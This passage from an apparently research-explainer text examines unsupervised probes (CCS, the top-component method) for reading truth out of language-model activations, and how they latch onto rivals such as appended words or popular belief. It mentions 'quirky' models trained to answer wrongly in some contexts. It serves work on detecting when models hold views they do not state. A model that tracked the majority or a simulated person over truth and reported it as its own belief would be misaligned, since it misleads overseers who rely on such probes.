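2. Group the midpoints with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
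3. Within each cluster, centre the "Yes" activations and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Do the same, separately, for the "No" activations.
4. Train CCS or the top-component method on the result.

Averaging a pair's two activations cancels any contrastive feature, so clusters of these midpoints should reflect what the two texts share rather than truth. In the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", pairs that end in the same word should form a cluster. Centring within each cluster then removes the rival ℓw, the product of the answer label and the word, and leaves truth. It would remove Alice's opinion in the same way.

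On Mistral 7B with random words appended to film reviews, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53 to 77 per cent and the top-component method from 51 to 81 per cent. A supervised probe reached 94 per cent. Averaged over six models, both methods improved consistently at four different depths. The study tested the probes on activations with ordinary centring, so the gains came from better directions and did not require clustering new questions.

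The procedure works only if the shared part of the rival is visible in the midpoints, which is likely when someone has written the rival into the prompt. The rival must also be largely unrelated to truth. If Alice were right about 90 per cent of the reviews, 90 per cent of the cluster in which she says "positive" would be positive. Centring within clusters would then remove her opinion but leave truth with only 36 per cent of its variance, by the same formula as for unbalanced datasets.

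Rivals that nobody planted are harder to remove. Write β for popular belief about a question, +1 if most people would answer "Yes" and −1 otherwise, and t for the correct answer, as before. The contrastive features are ℓβ and ℓt. Clustering would remove ℓβ only if the midpoints revealed β, and it would preserve ℓt only if they did not reveal t. The study acknowledges the second requirement and says that it seems to hold in practice. But the second direction that Schouten and Bloem found in Llama-2-7b represents exactly t, since adding "not" does not change whether the underlying claim is true. If that direction were prominent enough to shape the clusters, each cluster would contain questions with the same correct answer, and centring would erase truth along with the rival.

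The study also tested prompts that ask for careful answers, using CommonClaim, a set of statements that includes many common misconceptions. The figures are percentage accuracy on Mistral 7B.

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Instructions to Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| CCS with clustering | 65 | 74 | 76 |
| Top-component method, with or without clustering | 66 | 79 | 79 |
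| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

Clustering made no real difference. The study concludes that there was no distracting feature to remove and that the prompt had changed the knowledge feature itself. The last row suggests another reading, because a supervised probe did equally well under all three prompts. The correct answers were therefore equally readable each time, but an unsupervised method found them more easily under some prompts than others. This evidence, which the similar experiment by Farquhar and colleagues lacked, favours the explanation that truth was present under the plain prompt but less prominent.

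### Adding further constraints

Truth satisfies many conditions besides negation consistency, and each extra condition might rule out some rival probes. Burns and colleagues sketched how conjunctions could be used, and Bashkansky and colleagues used them, but in both cases only to determine which of a probe's two classes is the true one.

Conjunctions could also test whether a probe tracks anything like a belief. A probe that follows an appended word would often fail, because nothing makes it classify "A and B" as false whenever B is false. A coherent person's beliefs would pass, but some collective opinions might not. Suppose one person accepts only A, another accepts only B, and a third accepts both. Two of the three accept A and two accept B, but only one accepts "A and B". Conjunctions could in principle separate truth from majority opinion on such questions. They would not help where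 most people are mistaken about a single fact. The test also requires the language model itself to work out whether the combined claims are true.

EleutherAI's VINC-S method can include another condition, that the probe give similar answers to paraphrases of the same statement. The reasoning is that a consistent person would be about equally confident in every wording. EleutherAI compares this with image recognition, where training a classifier to give the same answer for altered copies of a picture can improve its accuracy.

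The condition penalises a probe only for following a feature that varies between the versions. If each paraphrase of a review ends in a freshly chosen "Banana" or "Shed", a probe that follows the word will give inconsistent answers and incur a penalty, but it will incur none if all versions of the review end in the same word. The researcher therefore has to know, or guess, which features to vary. Rewording a question about a disputed political claim, for example, will not change what either party believes about it, so it will not penalise a probe that tracks one party's beliefs.

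More recent work has used constraints to evaluate probes. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* pairs harmful claims, such as stereotypes, with harmless counterparts and completes each with "Yes" and "No". It states explicitly that its aim is not to improve probing. Call the probe's outputs p₁ and p₂ for the harmless claim with "Yes" and "No", and q₁ and q₂ for the harmful claim. Accepting the harmless claim should go with rejecting the harmful one, so p₁ should be close to q₂ and p₂ close to q₁. One of its two measures, the Contradiction Index, is

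p₁q₁ + p₂q₂,

which is large when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. Outputs of 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89 give 0.17, a low value. Now reverse the probe, so that the outputs become 0.08, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.11. The index is still 0.17, although the probe now endorses the harmful claim. The other measure, Polar Consistency, also stays the same. To tell the two cases apart, one must know which claims are harmful.

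The study's control condition is more informative. It replaces "not" with a meaningless string of letters, so that the two claims no longer contradict each other. Across 16 models, scores fell only for those that had separated harmful from harmless claims well. A probe that depends on meaning should be sensitive to this change, while one that responds only to an extra word need not be. But a probe that tracks what is socially acceptable to say would also be sensitive to it, since the harmful claims are both false and unacceptable.

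Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried two other remedies in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which summarises the tests on Llama 3.1 8B described earlier. One combines several predictors into an ensemble, and the other combines unsupervised methods with training on easy questions whose answers are known. Both sometimes beat the alternatives, but no technique did reliably well across all the challenges.

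The simplest ensemble for CCS would be a majority vote among restarts. In the two-feature model, when the truth feature is a third as large as its rival, a strict majority of ten runs would track truth less than 1 per cent of the time. Voting helps when errors differ from run to run, but here most runs make the same error.

### The beliefs of a simulated person

Farquhar and colleagues object that a language model may represent the beliefs of many different people. Adding more logical conditions does not answer this objection, because a person's mistaken beliefs can satisfy negation, conjunction and paraphrase conditions as well as the truth does.

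Suppose a dataset contains 100 logically independent basic claims and any number of compound claims built from them with "and", "or" and "not". The answers to the basic claims determine the answer to every compound claim, so requiring logical consistency rules out an enormous number of labellings. But it still allows all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of answering the basic claims, each of which is a coherent set of beliefs that a person could hold. The model will not represent most of these sets, so the objection applies only to the few that it represents prominently.

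The best empirical reply comes from Mallen and colleagues' experiments with quirky models. They trained CCS probes only on Alice's contexts, where the model answers truthfully, and the probes rarely switched to Bob's wrong answers in his contexts. But knowing which contexts are truthful is already information about truth, and CCS did much worse without that information.

In reply, Burns proposed distinguishing human opinion from the model's belief by how unsure a probe is on questions that no human can answer. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe's outputs are not the model's probabilities, because the confidence loss pushes them from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.99 and 0.01 however confident the model itself is.

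Longer training can change a probe's result on Burns's test. Suppose a feature is only a tenth as strong on an unanswerable question as on an ordinary one. If ordinary scores have a size of 5, the probe gives the unanswerable question a probability of 0.62, which looks suitably unsure. If further training raises ordinary scores to 30, the same question gets 0.95. Comparing each score with the probe's typical score would avoid this problem, but it would not help with a simulated person who has confident opinions about questions that nobody can answer.

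Another possible reply is to look also at how the model uses its activations. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that a pattern of activations must meet to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use it for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. They illustrate the second condition with someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts carry the right information, but the uncle neither believes them nor acts on them.

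CCS tests only whether the activations contain a certain kind of information, not whether the model uses it. A researcher could test for use by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. This would rule out directions the model ignores. But a model predicting Bob's next sentence uses its representation of Bob's beliefs, so the test would single out the model's own view only in a task where the model relies on that view.

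### What a few labels would settle

The rules fail in different ways, and each would need some further fact that the unlabelled activations do not contain.

| Rule | What the user would have to know |
|---|---|
| Keep the lowest loss | Truth is larger than every rival that training can find |
| Take the first eigenvector | Truth ranks first and is not mixed with a related feature |
| Normalise within clusters | The midpoints reveal the rival but not the correct answer |
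| Require consistent conjunctions | The coherent beliefs that the probe follows are true ones |
| Require the same score for paraphrases | Which rewordings would change the rival's answer |
| Test whether the model uses the direction | In which tasks the model relies on its own view |

A small number of labels could replace most of this knowledge. Suppose a user has narrowed the candidates to one probe for truth and one for popular belief, which agree on 90 per cent of questions. The user can match their signs without labels, by making them agree on most questions. The user then needs one labelled question on which the probes agree, to learn which class is true, and one on which they disagree, to learn which probe to keep. If the user labelled questions at random, 29 labels would give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one disagreement.

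The second of those labels is hard to get because it must come from a question on which popular belief is wrong. A person who shares that belief will label the question incorrectly and keep the wrong probe.
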